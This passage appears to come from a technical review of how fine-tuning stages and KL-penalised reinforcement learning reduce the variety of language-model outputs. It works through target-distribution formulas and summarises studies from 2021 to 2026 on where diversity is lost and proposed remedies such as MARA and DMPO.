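The KL-penalised objective has an exact optimum, which follows from the result for an entropy bonus. By the identity above, maximising E[R(y)] − β·D(π‖π_ref) is the same as maximising an entropy bonus βH(π) together with a modified reward, R(y) + β log π_ref(y). The optimum under an entropy bonus is proportional to exp(reward/β). Substituting the modified reward gives

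π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

This is the target distribution, and it is specific to each prompt. Substituting it into the objective gives β log Z − β·D(π‖π*), so training with the penalty amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence from π*.

Suppose a reference model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the last two earn a reward.

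| | Answer A (reward 0) | Answer B (reward 1) | Answer C (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Target at β = 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.007% | 75% | 25% |

Lowering β removes the bad answer, but B remains three times as likely as C because the target distribution preserves the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers. An entropy bonus alone would make B and C equally likely. The KL penalty therefore preserves existing variety among equally good answers but doesn't add any. Later work proved that this target distribution can lack variety.

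In *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpreted the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the probability of each answer before any evidence of its quality. The factor exp(R(y)/β) acts as the likelihood, the strength of the evidence that an answer is good. The target is the posterior, which combines the two. β sets how much the reward counts as evidence. At β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds against an answer with zero reward by about 22,000.

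Korbak and colleagues argued that plain reward maximisation is the wrong goal for a language model. If one answer has the highest reward, the optimal policy gives it all the probability, so collapse is the correct solution. With a KL penalty, the goal is instead to match a target distribution, and training is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimising reverse KL. Developers can then ask separately whether the target is the distribution they want and whether training comes close to it.

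### Training directly towards a target distribution

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021) had already separated these questions. They first defined a target distribution p that met some requirement while staying as close as possible to the original language model, then trained the policy π to minimise the forward divergence, D(p‖π). The requirement could apply to the model's output as a whole, for instance that half of all generated biographies are about women, which a score for individual texts cannot express.

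Samples from the target would allow ordinary likelihood training, but they are hard to obtain. The algorithm instead samples from a version of the policy and weights each text by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the sampler. Suppose the target gives B 75% and C 25%, as in the table at β = 0.1, and the samples come from the current policy, which gives them 90% and 10%. Each B then gets a weight of 0.83 and each C a weight of 2.5. C is rarer in the samples, but each C counts three times as much as each B, so the average update moves the policy towards the target.

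The penalty for dropping an answer depends on the direction of the divergence. If the policy drops C entirely, the forward divergence becomes infinite, while the reverse divergence is only 0.29, which at β = 0.1 lowers the KL-penalised objective by 0.029. In practice, even the forward method can't give weight to C unless C appears in the samples.

Khalifa and colleagues compared the methods on 17 tasks, such as including a particular word or expressing a particular sentiment. Plain policy-gradient training satisfied the requirements quickly but moved far from the original model and produced repetitive text. Ziegler's KL-penalised method earned slightly more reward than Khalifa's, but its wording was less varied and its training less stable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forward KL, because the two methods also had different targets. Ziegler's penalty trades reward against closeness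 to the original model, whereas Khalifa's target excludes any text that fails the requirement.

The weights can vary widely between samples, which makes training noisy. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) reduced this noise by subtracting a baseline, a technique from reinforcement learning. The baseline is 1, the average weight when the policy itself supplies the samples, and subtracting it changes the weights for B and C to −0.17 and 1.5. Because B's weight is now negative, the update directly lowers the probability of that overproduced answer. The paper reports that training became more stable and needed fewer samples.

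## Which stage of fine-tuning removes variety: the evidence from 2022 to 2026

In 2022, users of OpenAI's fine-tuned models noticed that repeated answers to a prompt were much more alike than those of earlier models trained only to predict text. Many blamed RLHF. Researchers have since compared models before and after each stage of fine-tuning, and in several of these comparisons, much of the variety was lost during SFT, before training used any reward. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning erases the missing variety or only stops it from appearing by default.

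### Random numbers from text-davinci-002

An early example came from text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned relative of GPT-3. When users asked it for a random integer between 0 and 100, it gave 97 far more often than any other number, while the original GPT-3 model, davinci, spread its answers more evenly. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on samples that human raters had scored highly, rather than with RLHF. Before this was known, many people attributed the loss of variety to RLHF, because reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy.

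In a follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, the AI safety company Conjecture repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and on code-davinci-002, the base model for both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The RLHF model did not settle on 97. On four prompts, including one that imitated a Python session and one that imitated a command line, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the other two models. On a fifth prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, although text-davinci-002 rarely gave a number in the right range. Conjecture suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps entropy close to the base model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such constraint.

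In another early example, text-davinci-002 kept ending a story by having the narrator walk out. When Conjecture gave part of the story to davinci at a temperature of 0.3, the narrator left in six of ten continuations, so the ending was not unique to the newer model.

This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. Conjecture tried only a few prompts, and OpenAI's interface did not reveal the probability of every token, so the entropies were uncertain. Conjecture accepted GPT-4 as an example of RLHF lowering entropy after OpenAI published its technical report on the model. One reader also objected that next-token entropy could look normal even in a model that ended every story with a wedding party. Most later studies have compared whole answers instead.

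### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Both versions summarised Reddit posts. SFT used about 120,000 posts with summaries, and the reward model learned from about 64,000 human comparisons. For each post, the team sampled 16 summaries at a temperature of 1.

| Measure | 16 summaries of one post | One summary each of many posts |
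|---|---|---|
| Wording (EAD) | Much less varied after RLHF | Slightly less varied |
| Meaning (Sentence-BERT) | Much less varied after RLHF | Slightly less varied |
| Contradiction (NLI) | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference |

Five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models, showed the same trends.

Best-of-16 sampling helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. The SFT model generates 16 summaries of a post and the reward model selects one, without changing any weights. Across posts, the selected summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain why RLHF summaries of different posts resembled each other.

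Developers had adopted the KL penalty partly to prevent collapse, but raising its coefficient made the summaries of each post less varied and lower in quality.

The main comparison starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't measure how much variety SFT had already removed. Studies of other stages disagreed. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, while two studies from 2025 pointed to DPO in story writing and to SFT in reasoning. None tested whether the training data mattered more than the method.

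### Three branches of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues addressed this in April 2026 with Olmo 3, whose developers published the training data and the model's weights after every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints, all with about 7 billion weights: the base model, three stages of Think, three stages of Instruct, and six versions of RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from each checkpoint on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions.

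The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a share of the base model's average embedding distance.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct are trained with the same three methods but lose variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Think's SFT examples come from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so a model that imitates them accurately has little variety left for DPO to remove. Instruct's examples come from more sources, so it has more variety to lose during DPO. However, the sources the study names for Instruct are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which are all OpenAI models.

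The comparison in the table is imperfect because Instruct's SFT starts from the weights of Think after SFT instead of the base model. The −38% therefore combines a 62% loss with a partial recovery. No run trained the base model directly on Instruct's data, and no run changed only the number of teachers. The second round of SFT restored about 40% of the variety that the first had removed.

Reinforcement learning also affected the two branches differently, though both used checkable rewards. It slightly increased variety in Think, mainly in code and summaries, and reduced it in Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct, the largest loss at any stage other than SFT. The team suggests that Think's variety had already reached its minimum, so reinforcement learning could only leave it unchanged or increase it.

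RL-Zero's 93% does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. In story writing it kept nearly all the base model's variety, but a judge model preferred its stories to the base model's only half the time. Its training did not reward stories, so they were unlikely to change much. Versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

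All these models are small by current standards, and larger ones could behave differently. The low sampling temperature probably makes the losses look smaller than they are. Six of the 15 tasks overlapped with the fine-tuning data by 7% to 30%, though the other nine showed the same pattern.

### Wording, meaning and mistakes

The base model's 16 answers to a prompt contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct meanings, according to the Vendi score. After all the fine-tuning stages, this number fell to about 1.8 for both Think and Instruct. On GSM8K it was 1.3, so 16 answers had little more variety than one.

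Variety in wording did not follow this pattern. Between the base model and Think, the distinct-n-gram score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in the n-gram score may come from the base model repeating itself within a story. Conjecture saw davinci repeat the same few lines indefinitely at a low temperature, and such repetition lowers any count of distinct phrases. The fall in embedding distance doesn't depend on this explanation.

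Some of the lost variety consisted of errors, and how much depended on the task, as Karouzos and colleagues found.

| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 83% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | Less than 10% |

The absolute difference in variety between the base and fine-tuned models can be small when only correct answers are counted. The base model's correct answers had about 1.7 effective meanings per prompt, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the fine-tuned models on most of these tests.

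Variety among answers affects majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is on algebra problems, where a version of RL-Zero and a version of Think that answered without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

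Voting can also reinforce a shared error. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every model because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Whether SFT creates sameness or reveals it

Fortier and colleagues argued in August 2026 that the sameness is already present in base models. They first sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from two sizes each of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. For most requests, the average cosine similarity between answers was already above 0.7 after SFT. DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly, and the same requests tended to produce the most uniform answers at each stage (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99).

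This result matches the Olmo 3 study's finding that much of the narrowing appears by the end of SFT. It can't show whether SFT causes the narrowing, because the test included no base model for comparison. Base models don't answer requests reliably, and the special prompts they need would have changed the test.

To find out what SFT adds, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught only the format and covered none of the test topics. The model still had favourite images for most topics, such as a river for time. The team then added one metaphor about each test topic and trained again. The image in the added metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's answers if it was already the model's favourite, and in 1% to 12% if it had been the sixth most common.

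Fortier and colleagues also tried implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich. A single food metaphor per topic had no lasting effect, and the model went on describing time as a river. They concluded that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their next experiment weakens that conclusion, because the model learned a food metaphor from five to seven copies, less than 1% of the training set. Commercial datasets contain millions of examples, and a few teacher models could easily repeat a pattern more often than that.

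Their strongest evidence comes from prompting base models without fine-tuning them. Given the prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the Llama base model compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." added at the start, 87% of its metaphors were about rivers. A base model can converge as strongly as an assistant if the prompt makes it write like one.

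This result is consistent with the Olmo 3 study if a base model can imitate many kinds of writer and the helpful assistant is one of the more predictable ones. SFT would then make that writer the default, though it may also reduce variety in other ways. Some of the sameness that seems to originate in the base model may come from earlier assistants' output in its pretraining data. Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues think this may be because its pretraining data contained more assistant-like text.

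The most common images also depend on the prompt and the training. When the team put nature-themed metaphors in the prompt as examples, the base model shifted towards images such as mist, seeds and fog. The most common image for a topic sometimes differed between the base model, the team's fine-tuned version and Meta's. The test is also narrow, since it covered only metaphors on five topics, and the SFT experiments used a single base model.

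### The same answers from different models

The 100 requests came from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Fortier and colleagues say that these requests have many acceptable answers but get similar ones, both from a single model and across different models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind* found this sameness in fine-tuned models of many families and sizes. A user who switches to another developer's model may therefore get much the same ideas.

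Fortier and colleagues found some of the same agreement between base models. The table shows each model's most common image when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help."

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
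| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |

All three models favoured the same image for doubt and for language. Their images for hope differed but all involved light, and their images for nostalgia had little in common. Since these models had not been trained with SFT or RLHF, overlapping pretraining text is a more likely cause of the similarities than shared human preferences. The original finding about fine-tuned models could have further causes, such as developers training on the outputs of the same few teacher models.

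### Models that are too varied

A model that imitates people should give answers that vary as much as theirs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people choose four survey options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the collision probability is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. A model that chooses them with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% has a collision probability of 0.535. The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by people's, here 1.78. It is above 1 when the model varies too little and below 1 when it varies too much.

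They showed that SFT on a limited sample can err either way. For a single next token, the expected ratio over many training runs is

E[R] = 1 + (variance + |b|² + 2p·b) / C(p)

Here p is the target distribution, C(p) is its collision probability, and b is the model's average error for each token. The variance is how much the model's probabilities differ from run to run. Suppose the target is an even split, but half the runs learn 60–40 and half learn 40–60. The average is right, but every run has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50, so variance alone makes models look collapsed.

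The last term can be negative and outweigh the other two. If the target is 90–10 and every run learns 70–30, b is −0.2 for the common answer and +0.2 for the rare one. The squared error adds 0.08 but the last term subtracts 0.32, so the collision probability falls from 0.82 to 0.58. The model is then more varied than the target, with R at about 0.71.

Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the target's and the model's collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence, D(p‖q). SFT minimises this divergence, so a model trained well on enough data from the target population must approach that population's variety.

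They tested this on four small models already trained to follow instructions, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from three large opinion surveys, with a demographic group described in the prompt. Three of the models varied too little, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth started close to 1. After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on small samples sometimes made the match worse. On one survey, the ratio for the model that had started close to 1 first rose to 2.22.

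On programming problems, the Qwen models' solutions were initially more varied than accepted human solutions, and the Gemma models' were less varied. Fine-tuning on human programs moved both towards the human level.

These experiments started from models that developers had already fine-tuned, so they don't show where the original loss occurred. The survey test also used the probabilities models gave to listed options, and varying those is much easier than writing varied free text. But the experiments do show that imitation doesn't inherently cause collapse when the examples are varied and plentiful. This supports the explanation that Think narrowed because of the answers it imitated. It also limits how far the food-metaphor result extends, since a few thousand answers produced a change that a handful of examples could not.

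### Contested questions and other points of view

Among the 15 tasks in the Olmo 3 study, Think lost the most variety on TruthfulQA (−79%) and PRISM (−78%), a set of prompts that includes contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues treat both results as evidence that a model trained to imitate two teachers can't represent a range of perspectives. PRISM is the better evidence, because TruthfulQA's questions have correct answers, so less disagreement among the responses could be an improvement.

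On the contradiction measure, Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted one another more than they agreed, but Instruct's did not. Instruct seems to have lost variety in the positions it took as well as in how it expressed them, unless Think's contradictions are mere inconsistency.

A model may have a narrow default and still express other views on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (October 2026) tested both the default views and those available on request. Their questions were everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, each representing one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six scales, they used SFT to train separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each end. They tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had kept out of training.

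Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly every neutral question. At first they still chose the other side when the prompt included a description of that view and an instruction to follow it. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side despite the instruction. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1 had similar effects, which became stronger as the team weakened the KL penalty.

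Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in free-form answers, though this ability also declined with more training. The training was deliberately one-sided, unlike that of commercial assistants, so the results show what such training can do, not how much it has affected current products.

Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which of the two options matched a described view, without asking them to adopt it. On most of the questions where instructions failed, the model got this wrong too. They then took copies of Llama-3.1 that had lost nearly all of both abilities and trained them briefly to identify the matching option. On new questions, both abilities rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had left much of the underlying knowledge in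 place. However, the two kinds of prompt were worded similarly, so some of the improvement may be transfer between related tasks.

### Whether prompting can bring variety back

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of variety to the human judgements used in preference training. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, annotators tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This preference for familiar text is called typicality bias, and a reward model that predicts the annotators' choices perfectly will reproduce it.

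The formula for the target distribution under a KL penalty shows what this would do. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus τ·log π_ref(y), where τ is the strength of the taste for typical text. The target then becomes

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + τ/β)·exp(quality/β) / Z

If three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and τ equals β, their target probabilities are 78%, 20% and 2%. This has the same effect as applying a temperature of 0.5 to the probabilities of whole answers.

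Typicality bias can't directly explain a loss of variety at SFT, where annotators don't compare answers, but it could contribute indirectly through the training data. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on samples that raters had scored highly, and Instruct's SFT data came partly from GPT-4, which had gone through RLHF. Both models could have picked up earlier annotators' tastes by imitating this data.

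The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* requires no training, only a prompt that asks the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. If the answers vary, fine-tuning can't have removed all variety from what the model can write.

Karouzos and colleagues concluded the opposite, that changes at inference alone can't restore variety, but they tested a different change. They made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. The final answers were about as similar to one another as before, apart from slight increases in variety on stories and formatting instructions. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. This is good evidence that the reasoning format was not suppressing variety, but the experiment didn't test a prompt that asks for several different answers.

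The two approaches also measure different kinds of variety. The Olmo 3 study compared 16 answers that the model wrote separately, so it could not use earlier answers to avoid repetition. A model writing a list can use its earlier items this way, but it might still produce the same five metaphors in every run. That would give a single user several options, but every user would get the same ones. A direct test would be to generate lists from the Olmo 3 checkpoints in many separate runs, then measure variety within each list and across all the lists combined.

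## What the KL-penalised objective asks for: the analyses of 2024 to 2026

Training with a KL penalty moves a language model towards a target distribution in which an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β). If the target gives nearly all its probability to one kind of answer, better optimisation will make the model less varied. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common training settings produce such targets. Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence, or to the way probabilities change during training.

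### The odds between two answers

GX-Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers under the target G. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

log(G(y₁)/G(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

The first term comes from the reference model and the second from the reward.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which the team describes as a common setting, the log-ratio of their target probabilities is 0.1/β = 100, so the target makes the higher-reward answer about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so with such a small β the target puts nearly all its probability on one answer per prompt. A plain entropy bonus has the same problem, because reward gaps affect the odds between answers in the same way.

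If the two rewards are equal, as they are for any two correct answers in most RLVR, the second term is zero. An answer that is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model is then 15 times as likely in the target at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this by training a toy policy to choose among 100 tokens, and it never came to favour the rarer of the correct tokens. Adding an entropy bonus with coefficient α changes the odds to 15 to the power β/(β + α), or about 3.9 to 1 when the coefficients are equal. However, the bonus also flattens the odds against bad text. With equal coefficients, a text with a reference probability of one in a trillion gets a weight of one in a million before the reward term is applied.

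In the third case, both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ. A familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while a better but less familiar one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two answers are equally likely in the target when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13.

| β | Odds in the target |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 for the familiar answer |
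| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 for the familiar answer |
| 0.1 | 1.8 to 1 for the better answer |
| 0.01 | About 10 billion to 1 for the better answer |

Both answers are common only when β is close to 0.13. Another pair of answers would need a different β, so no single β can balance every pair.

Under this analysis, a stronger KL penalty should bring a model's variety closer to that of the SFT model, because the target approaches the reference model as β rises. Kirk and colleagues found instead that a stronger penalty made summaries of the same post less varied, which must be an effect of the training process and not of the target.

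### Preference collapse

A reward gap can also reflect disagreement between people. Reward models are usually trained so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is exp(R_A)/(exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)). If 60% of annotators prefer A, the gap between the rewards is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. When the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the target at β = 1 matches the annotators' 60–40 split. At β = 0.05, the coefficient in Kirk's experiments, the target raises the odds of 1.5 to the twentieth power, which gives A a probability of 99.97%. The trained policy would almost never give the answer that 40% of people prefer, even though the reward model represents the disagreement correctly.

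*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case of this bias "preference collapse". Its remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual KL penalty with a term meant to make the policy's probabilities match people's preferences. For two answers, an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1 would do this, because the target would then be proportional to exp(R). But that target would not keep the policy close to the reference model, which matters when most possible texts are gibberish.

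### Why non-zero probability is not enough

Some researchers still rely on KL and entropy terms to prevent collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained two language models against each other, somewhat like a GAN. A generator inserts mistakes into correct steps of mathematical solutions, and a process reward model, which grades individual steps, learns to detect them. Both models' objectives include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which the paper presents as a way to avoid mode collapse.

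With either term, the optimal policy gives every answer a nonzero probability as long as the reference model does, which is one argument for this view. But that probability can be far too small to matter. In the example with odds of e¹⁰⁰, the worse answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a computer that had sampled a billion answers every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have drawn it. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore call a target multimodal only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability.

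Juneja and colleagues also use the two terms to prove that their game has a single equilibrium. This makes training more stable, but the generator could still produce only a narrow range of mistakes at that equilibrium. In their experiments, removing the entropy bonus lowered the accuracy of a solver guided by the reward model from 85.2% to 80.9%. This suggests that the bonus helps training, though accuracy is only an indirect sign of how varied the generator's mistakes were. To prevent forgetting, they also trained the reward model on mistakes from earlier versions of the generator, so old kinds of mistake stayed in the training data even if the generator stopped making them.

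### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards in each batch of sampled answers so that all good answers are equally likely in the target distribution.

1. The developer chooses a threshold τ for what counts as a good answer. With right-or-wrong rewards this can be a constant, and with a reward model it can be an upper percentile of the batch.
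2. Among the sampled answers with a reward of at least τ, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. It replaces the reward of every good answer y with R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).
4. It leaves the rewards of all other answers unchanged.
5. It updates the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning step.

Suppose two correct answers each have a reward of 1, and the reference model makes the first 15 times as likely as the second. The first is the anchor and keeps its reward. At β = 0.1, the second gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 15, or 0.27, which raises its reward to 1.27. This bonus multiplies the second answer's weight in the target distribution by exp(0.27/0.1), or about 15, which cancels the reference model's preference. At β = 0.001, the bonus needed is only 0.003.

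With a reverse KL penalty, this change is equivalent to using the anchor's reference probability for every good answer. MARA therefore relaxes the penalty for good answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. If the reward is no lower for strange wording, a strange but correct answer will be as likely in the target distribution as a natural one.

The target gives each good answer equal probability, so an idea's share depends on how many good answers express it. If a thousand good answers express one idea and ten express another, the first idea gets 99% of the probability among good answers. MARA can also raise an answer's reward only if the answer appears in a batch, so it can't recover answers that the model never samples.

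The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing a single number, while with MARA, many runs produced both about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model already preferred, but the rest settled on 2. The target can't explain those, because it always leaves 1 more likely, but sampling noise could, as in Williams's two-action learner.

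In a second experiment, the team trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts with a reward model, comparing MARA with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). GRPO and RLOO both sample several answers to each prompt and judge each answer against the rewards of the others, so they need no separate critic. The table shows results on new prompts, with ten answers to each, scored by a different reward model.

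| Training | Reward | Wording (EAD) | Meaning (embedding distance) | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved the reward and the variety of wording, but embedding distance stayed below its level before training. One would expect this from a target that treats every text as a separate answer. The number of distinct answers, which has a standard error of about 0.25, rose noticeably only with the forward penalty.

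The third experiment concerned drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules and a computationally intensive simulation scores them. With 10,000 evaluations, the standard method, REINVENT, found an average of 6,569 different molecules scoring at least 0.80 on the first task, and MARA found 6,834. On a stricter version of the task, with a threshold of 0.85, REINVENT averaged 1,098 and MARA 1,235. MARA's advantage depends on a setting called sigma. With its best sigma on the stricter task, REINVENT found 1,488, more than MARA did with any of the three values tested. Broad measures of variety in molecular structure hardly changed.

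### Whether reverse KL is to blame

Other researchers trace collapse to the direction of the divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes the choice of divergence as a neglected way to reduce diversity loss in RLVR. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL and introduces Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO). DMPO constructs a target distribution for each group of sampled answers and trains the policy by approximately minimising forward KL. The paper reports gains of 3.8% to 4.7% on optimisation tasks, 2.0% on mathematics and 2.3% on tasks unlike the training data. In its training runs, GRPO's answers shrank to fewer than 200 tokens, while DMPO's stayed at about 400.

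GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction of the KL divergence matters most when a model is too simple to match its target. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimising reverse KL placed the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spread it over both. With a flexible model that had a separate probability for each outcome, both directions recovered both peaks. A large language model is closer to the second case, so a failure to cover several modes may come from the target.

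Changing the penalty to forward KL is also different from training towards a target with forward KL. If the objective is E[R] − β·D(π_ref‖π), the optimal policy is

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the earlier example in which a reference model gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10% and only the last two earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, a forward penalty gives them 6%, 71% and 24%. The second answer is still three times as likely as the third, just as with a reverse penalty, and the bad answer is much more common than the 0.007% it gets with reverse KL.

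A forward penalty softens the effect of unequal rewards. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the target distribution at β = 0.001 favours the better answer by about 200 to 1, compared with 10⁴³ to 1 under a reverse penalty. The worse answer would still appear only about 0.5% of the time.

Common training software complicates this dispute because it can't compute the KL divergence over all possible answers, so it estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that an estimate can have the right average but the wrong gradient. One example is the estimator log(π/π_ref), computed for each sampled token. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding it directly to the training loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so there is effectively no penalty.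 The team found that subtracting it from the reward led to stable training on mathematics problems, while adding it to the loss could make training unstable.

GRPO usually adds a different estimator to the loss, r − 1 − log r, where r = π_ref/π. Its average gradient is −E[r·∇log π], with tokens sampled from π. The factor r reweights those tokens as if they came from the reference model, so this is the gradient of the forward divergence, D(π_ref‖π), for each next token. A program that appears to use a reverse penalty may therefore be using a forward one. If GRPO collapses with this estimator, a reverse penalty can't be the cause.

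DMPO's results are still compatible with the target-distribution analysis, because the method changes both the target and the divergence. To isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, researchers would have to train towards the same target with each direction. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is also more cautious than the preprint's. It describes the regulariser as shaping both the target and the divergence, whereas the preprint emphasised that mode coverage depends primarily on other factors.

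### Collapse without a fixed target

Some developers leave out the KL penalty, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Every way of dividing probability between equally rewarded answers is then optimal, so the result depends on the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this path for a softmax policy with a separate score for each outcome. If p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage, exact gradient updates change the odds between outcomes i and j at the rate

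d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Suppose the policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 60% and 30%, and a wrong one 10%. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1, so the log-ratio between them grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The more common answer becomes more likely relative to the other, even though both earn the same reward. Under the same equation, the odds between them rise from 2 to 1 to about 4 to 1 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and to about 10 to 1 by 0.1%.

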